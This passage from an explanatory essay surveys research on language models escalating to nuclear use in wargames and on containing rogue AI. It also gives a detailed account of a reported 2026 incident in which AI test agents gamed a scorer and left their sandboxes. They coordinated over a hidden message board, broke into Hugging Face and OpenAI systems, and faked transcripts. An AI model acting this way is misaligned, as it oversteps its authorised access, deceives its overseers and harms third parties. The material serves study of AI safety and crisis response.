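Researchers have used simulations to study how AI systems might act in such a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set up a world of eight invented nations. In each simulation, one language model played all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, a nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and could send messages to the others. The team tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. It told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them that they were in a simulation.

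All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even in the neutral setting. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons. Escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a much harsher scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender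 to all-out nuclear war.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near the battle. In 16 games, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of moves. Models did sometimes reduce the violence. After one side made a nuclear move of any kind, even just an announcement, the other chose a milder action on the next turn about a quarter of the time.

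In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that its training to be harmless sets a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

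One scenario directly tested the pressure to strike first by giving both sides intelligence that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 because it thought it was about to lose its chance. In another, Claude did nothing at first because its briefing also mentioned significant gaps in the intelligence. This reasoning resembles Petrov's, though Claude later escalated and won.

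### Why 95 percent overstates the danger

The 95 percent figure made headlines, but there are several reasons to distrust it as an estimate of anything outside the game. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for games in which both sides merely signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, so the two results are easy to confuse. Payne's category of tactical use also includes every option above a limited nuclear strike, two of which are threats against cities. A model that threatened a city without launching a strike would still count as having used a nuclear weapon.

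The game also included accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents and notes that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move, though one of those moves was a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 percent of its moves.

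The game's rules and scenarios also discouraged concessions. Territory generally went to whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would normally lose ground. One scenario included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". It is still striking that no model conceded, because humans sometimes accept a loss to avoid a worse one, but this is weak evidence that the models would refuse to compromise when compromise was to their advantage.

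A different design gives much lower numbers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 nuclear crises, with no territory to win. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. GLM had the highest rate, but nearly all of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 percent of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

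A small chance of nuclear use in each decision can become a much larger chance over a whole crisis, because a crisis contains many decisions. If each of 20 independent decisions carried a 1.9 percent chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike would be about 32 percent. Real decisions aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it helps to explain how nuclear strikes can be a small share of all moves and still occur in many games.

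The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in which launching always wins and the enemy cannot retaliate. In one version the model's side was already winning comfortably, so a launch was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese lowered it slightly, to 37 percent. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, but it threatened or used nuclear weapons in no more than 23 percent of answers in the tests by Jensen and colleagues.

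Several models refused to answer when asked directly, so Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game. This design removes refusal, which is also a behaviour, from the results.

### Human players and real stakes

A good test of whether models are unusually aggressive would have people play the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the others, and the differences depended on which model was playing. Jacquelyn Schneider, of the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme at Stanford, worked on both this study and the one by Rivera and colleagues.

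The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them act out a team's discussion or just name the team's actions. In the acted-out discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to each other. That matters because an expert who tells the others to wait may prevent a strike. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have held back where Payne's models did not.

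Rivera and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2021 study by Emery, which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suggested that this was because computer models do not count the non-material costs of war. Payne offers the related explanation that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, while a language model has nothing to fear. Human players in a wargame do not face real missiles either, but they do have careers, habits and colleagues who will remember what they did.

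*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. Much less has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models show how models behave but offer little insight into a crisis that humans control.

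### Advice and authority

The models in Payne's experiments played leaders who could launch nuclear weapons. In practice, officers and a head of government stand between a model's recommendation and a missile, and any of them can reject it. This limits what the experiments can show about today's risk. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that militaries already use such systems to advise human strategists.

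How much protection this gives depends on how they use the advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which leaves the model effectively in charge. The hurried approval of targets in Iran suggests that this worry is realistic. Models can also give inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. Staff who ask only once get a confident recommendation and don't learn that asking again might have produced a different one.

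Models also gave different advice to different countries. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences could be strategically appropriate, since states are in different positions. The differences could equally reflect how the training texts describe North Korea, and an adviser who cannot tell which explanation is right is a poor guide to what Pyongyang will do.

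### How AI could calm a crisis

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. If a president has 15 minutes to decide, and software cuts the time needed to sort radar and satellite data from ten minutes to one, the president gains nine minutes to think and make phone calls. That gain disappears if the military uses the saved time to act sooner, and competition with a fast enemy pushes the military to do so.

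Warning systems could also become more reliable. Scharre proposes checking any alarm with a second system that uses separate algorithms and separate data. With the invented numbers used earlier, two independent systems would both raise a false alarm on only one day in 100 million. Whereas an alarm from one system was about 100 times more likely to be false than true, an alarm from both would be about 100 times more likely to be true. All of this gain depends on the two systems' errors being independent. Two systems that read the same satellite would share its faults, and one piece of planted data could fool both.

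*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests using AI only to restrain escalation. The system, perhaps run by a third party under a treaty, could question or veto a human decision to escalate but never start an escalation itself. This would weaken the "always" half of Scharre's dilemma, and a government that feared losing its missiles would be reluctant to accept it. Panda and Reddie favour a more modest use, in which models write scenarios for exercises and help the human players think through how an adversary might respond. Leaders could then practise for a crisis more often without having to trust a model's judgement about war.

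More restrained models might help too. But GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other models, because its restraint made escalation safe for them and they adapted their play to it. The rules of Payne's game exaggerate this effect, but a cautious adviser on one side is still safest when the other side has one too.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have required human oversight.

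These promises leave many questions unanswered, including what counts as control. A president who approves a launch in four minutes because a screen shows incoming missiles is in control in one sense, and so was the missile commander in the invented crisis, who fired the first nuclear weapon himself with his leader's permission. Both governments in that crisis had kept the promise that seven real governments have made. Scharre would like the initial understanding between the United States and China to grow into one among all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with a clearer definition of control. A further promise, never to act on a warning from a single system, might have helped at hour 3, but neither Arden nor Brova could have checked that the other was keeping it.

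## Attacks by AI agents that no one ordered, and how states could stop them

A promise by a government to keep people in charge of its weapons does not cover software that attacks without orders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The damage was small compared with that of a war, but OpenAI and outside investigators have since described in detail how the attack began, how it spread and how long people took to notice.

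### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave every agent its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and did not allow it to use the internet or talk to the other agents. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

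Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave each other messages in a software library that all the sandboxes used. OpenAI later let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers got onto the internet, broke into an application on another cloud service and then moved on to Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. An internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the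 activity.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for the test's answers, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They had also read a paper about the test, and they concluded from it that the scorer would check how an agent had got its flag and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

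OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. Both accounts rely heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully reflect what drove them. METR also had to use AI tools to read much of this reasoning, and it says those tools are often unreliable. Some agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway. One paused after writing that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

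The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on July 12. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once, and OpenAI did not yet know that there was an attack. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the test. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

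The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed similar cases, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so a badly designed test at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

This episode is level 1 on the scale of conflict, a single strike or intrusion. The agents broke into a few companies' networks over a few days to get a better score. Nobody was using them against an enemy, so the episode was not war, and it belongs on the scale only as a sign of what agents can do. The level is debatable because OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to May 12, almost ten weeks before the alert. But those weeks included several training runs and tests, in which different agents kept finding similar ways around the controls. In a level 2 campaign, the attacks would continue with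 one purpose even after the developer had tried to stop them.

### What a sustained campaign would take

An agent that runs on its developer's computers stops when the developer switches it off. To keep running, it would first have to copy its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up an AI model, and start them on computers elsewhere. The July agents didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists this ability, called autonomous replication, among those for which researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model responsible and tightened access to its weights in general.

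The copies would then need computing power and money. The July agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but the agents themselves ran on OpenAI's computers, which was the expensive part. METR's investigation of what the agents had done gives some idea of the cost, as it used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free. Rogue agents would have to earn or steal money on that scale, or take over enough data centres to do without it, while people were looking for them.

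The July agents were furthest along in coordination. The agent that started the message board named a successor, which sent out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor. The agents settled on command words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and some deliberately ended their own runs, failing their tasks, to send the others information about the scorer. But discipline was uneven, and one agent complained that others were blocking its work and had "ignored our pause requests". A campaign of network attacks could probably work despite many such lapses, since a failed attempt would set it back very little.

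A campaign also has to survive attempts to remove it. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared software library. OpenAI rebuilt the library, which also wiped an earlier message board, but by the evening of July 8 the agents had a new board. This was closer to starting again than to surviving, because OpenAI had restarted its tests and new agents found another way round the controls. In its own analysis, OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded this kind of probing, so deleting the messages did not remove the tendency.

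To survive, an AI agent would need copies in places that its developer doesn't control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices and restarts once people relax their guard, though he accepts that it might run very slowly when spread out this way. He also describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify. People would have the best chance of stopping it then, if they noticed in time.

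To injure people directly, agents would have to reach *cyber-physical systems*, which are machines and installations run by networked software, such as drones, robots and power stations. The accounts by OpenAI and METR concern servers, data and login credentials. An agent's ability to get into a company's files doesn't necessarily mean it could run a power station, let alone the robots and factories that would let it do without people.

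Tests are an uncertain guide to any of these abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 count of unsanctioned actions online measures how often agents overstep, but not how long they could have kept going, since the institute shut the runs down. Tests can exaggerate the danger by using weak safeguards and impossible tasks, as OpenAI's did, or by letting agents work on a problem far longer than a customer would pay for. They can also understate it. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing than in real use, and a test in which nobody tries to remove an agent can't show whether it would survive removal.

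### The Robot Insurgency exercise

More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, the American research organisation RAND asked officials and analysts to respond to a simulated attack with all five of these features. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called Robot Insurgency, over two months from spring 2025. The participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including all 11 in the fourth run. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

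In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. By then the agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

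Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage, because the agents had spread so far. In every run, players wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks needed to organise any response.

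RAND wrote the agents' success into the scenario, so the exercise gives no evidence of how likely such an attack is. The designers say they deliberately steered the scenario towards loss of control because of its possible scale. The players' reactions are more informative, especially their disagreements in the first turn, when they had to act without knowing who had attacked them.

### Why the suspected attacker changes the response

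*Attribution* means working out who carried out an attack. The players in Robot Insurgency found it very hard to help the victims first and leave attribution for later, as police can in many crimes, because their best response to each suspect would have ruined their response to the others.

If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act assertively to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

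A government that mistakes a Chinese attack for the work of a rogue AI might share information about its defences with the attacker. The opposite mistake, blaming China for a rogue AI's attack, looks worse. The government would lose the partner it most needs and give the agents time to spread. It might also start a war between nuclear powers, which would take the conflict from level 2 to level 3 without the AI system having planned it. The pressure of a real crisis would probably make this mistake more likely, since players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

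The July attack gives a rough idea of how long attribution can take. The main intrusion began on July 11, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents nine days later. OpenAI was unusually well placed to find out because it owned the agents and had their records. A foreign government would have had neither, and might have had to decide whether to believe a company that said its software had acted without orders.

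Those records may become less reliable. METR found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained such fakes. The fakes investigators saw were small, easily spotted tests, and Greenblatt says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Still, the same technique could mislead an investigator, and a state could copy it to disguise its own attack as an accident.

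Smith and colleagues report two ways to reduce the danger. One is to invest in faster analysis of AI-enabled attacks, which players in every run wanted. This would probably depend on help from AI companies, which have most of the expertise. The other is to begin with steps that make sense whoever is responsible for the attack. Players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that may have been compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency, which would need to be set up beforehand to be of much use.

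### Switching off the right machines

In every run of the exercise, players tried to shut down the machines most at risk, and they came to doubt that the US government could do it. A targeted shutdown requires a list of the robots, vehicles and control systems in use, who made them, and which ones share the weakness the attacker is exploiting. The players had no such list, so they used the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for deciding which machines to shut down.

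The companies that make and run the machines would have to carry out much of the shutdown, and some of them are abroad. An off switch in software might fail if the attacker already controls the software, so some players wanted physical switches. Two of the groups discussed concerns about security and civil rights if many networked products had a shutdown switch, and an attacker could also target any switch that the government can use. Shutting down water pumps or hospital equipment could also kill people, which is an argument for manual backups that let operators disconnect a system from the network and keep it running.

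It's easier to isolate a data centre, at least when all the agents are in it. OpenAI could begin shutting down its test as soon as it understood what was happening, because the agents depended on its own computers. Isolating a data centre would achieve much less against copies spread over hundreds of sites in dozens of countries. Somani and colleagues conclude that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

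### Three extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do in that late stage. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on *Robot Insurgency*, assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to humanity and to the US government. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. This rules out cutting the power to one data centre, which would not work globally, and a treaty, which requires other countries to agree. Three options remain, and he has serious doubts about each.

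The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The area affected could exceed a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be strong over only about a tenth of that. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

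150 million km² of land × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid, which would hurt the AI but also cut off hospitals, water supplies and the people fighting it. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, it could recover first. The pulse would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold at once, particularly if the effect had to be global. If the targets are known, he says, cutting their power would probably be better.

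A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it. Large network companies could stop directing traffic to each other, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes. A second way is to shut down the root of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical of the three. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. More importantly, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, because the names exist for the convenience of humans.

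The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the busiest of these could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain, and Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown is impossible to achieve quickly enough to be useful. None of the three methods would destroy any copies of the AI, so people would still have to find and delete them, and organise this without the internet.

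The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would spread through the same computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. He rates such tools as more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though they remain highly speculative. Their main weakness is that a hunter might need as much independence as its target to keep up, in which case its owners could lose control of it too. But a government could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing power.

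Vermeer suggests combining the three, with hunter programs first, then an internet shutdown, and a nuclear pulse only as a last resort. These measures could interfere with each other. A hunter program travels over the same networks as its target, so a shutdown that traps the rogue copies also keeps the hunter from reaching them. A pulse strong enough to destroy the rogue AI's computers could also destroy the hunter's. The order would matter a great deal, and a government might have only one chance to get it right.

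His pessimism applies to a narrow case, because he excludes local measures and prior agreement with other countries. He says that preparation before a crisis would make better options available. If governments had already agreed on which systems each would disconnect, each could isolate its own infected systems, and nobody would need to cripple the whole internet or set off nuclear weapons over another country. His main conclusion is that prevention matters most, since there may be no good way to stop a rogue AI once it has spread worldwide.

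### Matching the response to the incident

Most incidents will be much smaller than the one Vermeer imagines, and a government needs a way to decide how strongly to respond. Gruetzemacher proposes a graduated scheme. He defines loss of control as narrowly as the International AI Safety Report does, so his scheme covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, he sees no point in planning a response, and he recommends making infrastructure harder to take over to prevent such cases.

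He divides the remaining cases by cause. In an *adversarial* incident, an AI system works against human control and adapts to what people do. In an *accidental* one, control fails for other reasons, for instance because many automated systems react to each other too fast for people to follow. Accidents need circuit breakers, which are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. An adversary requires escalation, in which leaders authorise each step and keep it in place until they are sure it has worked. He then sets out three classes of severity.

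| Class | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using counter-AI | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points at which a human must approve |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Cutting off networks and computing power, together with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
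| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. Class 2 could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for when humanity is about to be completely disempowered, and he generally advises against making it automatic because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

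Circuit breakers are the easiest part to introduce, because someone within a single company or country has the authority to halt the systems involved, whereas nobody could halt both sides in a flash war. Gruetzemacher wants the breakers to fail safe, so that a system disconnects if its breaker stops working. This rule would suit an AI company's test environment very well, but it would be less suitable for a power grid, where disconnection can do as much harm as the attack.

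He also distinguishes containing an AI from removing it. If a government restores the network while copies are still dormant, the crisis starts again, and the AI may have learned from its failure. So he wants the threat gone before anyone lifts the restrictions, and he thinks Vermeer's hunter programs would be more useful at this stage than in the first emergency. It is hard to prove that nothing is left. Replacing the networks and computers would make it almost certain, but he doubts any government would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

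The division between adversarial and accidental incidents is hard to apply. The July agents evaded their controls and experimented with faking their own records, which sounds adversarial. But they also fit Gruetzemacher's description of an accident, in which many agents begin to coordinate without anyone having planned it. He allows for some overlap, but a government choosing between an automatic reset and months of restrictions would have to guess what the agents were trying to do. For a small incident the guess hardly matters, because the first step for both types is to isolate the systems and stop the agents. It matters much more at class 1, where lifting the restrictions too early could allow an adversary to act again.

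People would accept strong measures more readily if the measures did less harm. Gruetzemacher therefore puts much of his hope in preparations such as secure food supplies, stocks of medicine and spare power capacity. A leader who knows that hospitals can manage for a week without a network can order a shutdown earlier. These preparations would be useful even if no AI system ever went rogue, because they would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a solar storm. He argues that they might also deter an AI system by making a bid for control less likely to succeed, though that depends on the system weighing its chances as a cautious human enemy would.

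No such scheme can begin until somebody recognises the incident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI had the information it needed well before July, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. But the people who led the response to the crashed software library on July 5 did not know how much the messages mattered. They repaired the library, and the tests resumed.

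## One state using AI to disarm or dominate the others

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals without unacceptable loss. A state that used such a lead would be at level 5 of the scale, control over all states. Nuclear weapons are the main reason no country is at that level today. North Korea is far poorer and weaker than the United States, but attacking it would still be very dangerous because some of its missiles might survive and hit a city. Wildeford and Delaney therefore describe a decisive advantage as one that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not seriously resist, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

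### Four ways to gain it

The most direct way to disarm a rival is a *counterforce strike*, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone can fire them. Silos and airfields don't move, so the hard part is finding missile trucks and submarines. AI could help by sorting through sensor data and by speeding up the design of better sensors. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime, and that most nuclear states have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attacker might therefore have to find only a handful of hidden targets. The attack becomes much harder once the defender is on alert and the trucks have scattered.

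Missile defence would then have to stop whatever survived, but today it could not stop much. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. He thinks AI could make interceptors cheap enough to design and produce that a superpower could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

Cyberattacks could delay or block the order to retaliate. Pimpale estimates that some missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Even a short disruption would therefore help the attacker. But governments have prepared for this. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if the government no longer exists. An attack on communications can also provoke a launch, as it did in the invented war between Arden and Brova.

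A state might instead outbuild everyone else. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that economic strength and general-purpose technology have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how this might happen: a country with an early lead in AI earns more from it, reinvests the money and pulls further ahead. In an invented example, if two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the faster one is about 8.5 times as large after ten years. A huge economy can pay for satellites and interceptors faster than rivals can respond to them, although its size alone does not remove any enemy missiles, as the North Korean case shows.

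### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a defender has 200 nuclear targets, such as silos and trucks, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p* multiplied by itself 200 times:

P(none survives) = p²⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
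| 0.9 | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 98% |

An attack with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon would probably still leave a defender with a large arsenal something to fire back. But if the defender had only 20 weapons, the attacker would have an 82 percent chance of destroying them all, so a minor nuclear power could lose its deterrent long before Russia did.

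An attacker can improve the odds of destroying a target whose position is known by firing more warheads at it. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of success, two independent shots raise that to 99 percent and three to 99.9 percent. Extra warheads don't help if the attacker is aiming at the wrong place, which is why AI matters more for finding targets than for hitting them.

The outcomes for different targets would not really be independent, because the same maps, software and plan would guide every weapon. Suppose the plan works perfectly 98 percent of the time, and the other 2 percent of the time a shared fault cuts the chance of destroying each of the 200 targets to one half. The average chance of destroying a target is still 99 percent, and the average number of survivors is still two, but the attacker now has a 98 percent chance of total success and a 2 percent chance of leaving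 about 100 targets intact. Shared errors can therefore make a strike more tempting while making its failure far worse. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so the attacker would not know whether the chance of a shared fault was 2 percent or 20 percent.

Decoys are a cheap way for the defender to use up the attacker's weapons. If each of the 200 targets has four convincing fakes, the attacker faces 1,000 objects and needs 3,000 warheads instead of 600 to fire three at each. An attacker with only 600 warheads could fire one at each of 600 objects. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of hitting, the attacker would destroy about 108 real targets and leave 92. AI might learn to tell the fakes from the real targets, but the defender could also use AI to design better fakes.

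Submarines change the result because one submarine can carry far more warheads than an ordinary target holds. Suppose that one of the 200 targets is a submarine carrying 64 warheads, and that the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking it and a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of the others. The chance of destroying everything falls from 82 to 74 percent. More importantly, the attacker now faces a one in ten chance that all 64 of the submarine's warheads survive.

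Missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles. The 44 American interceptors would almost certainly stop two single-warhead missiles, since 22 could be fired at each, if one miss did not make the next more likely. The same interceptors would stop only about 24 of the submarine's 64 warheads, and the other 40 would get through. Thousands of interceptors could stop many more, which is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the scheme viable.

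Calculation can't determine how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Pimpale suggests that an authoritarian government or one already at war might accept the loss of a city or two. Most leaders probably would not, and they would have to rely on an untested estimate of the chance of retaliation.

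### Could AI make such a strike possible?

The worry that one state could disarm another is older than modern AI. Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983, which suggested that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. He adds that the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The United States did not attack, so an apparent opportunity to disarm a rival isn't enough to start a war.

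Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that new technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. States have relied on concealment and on hardening, such as putting missiles in reinforced silos. Lieber says much more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing have weakened both. In a published exchange, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for extending this judgement to American missile submarines. This gap is serious because submarines are the part of an arsenal most likely to survive an attack.

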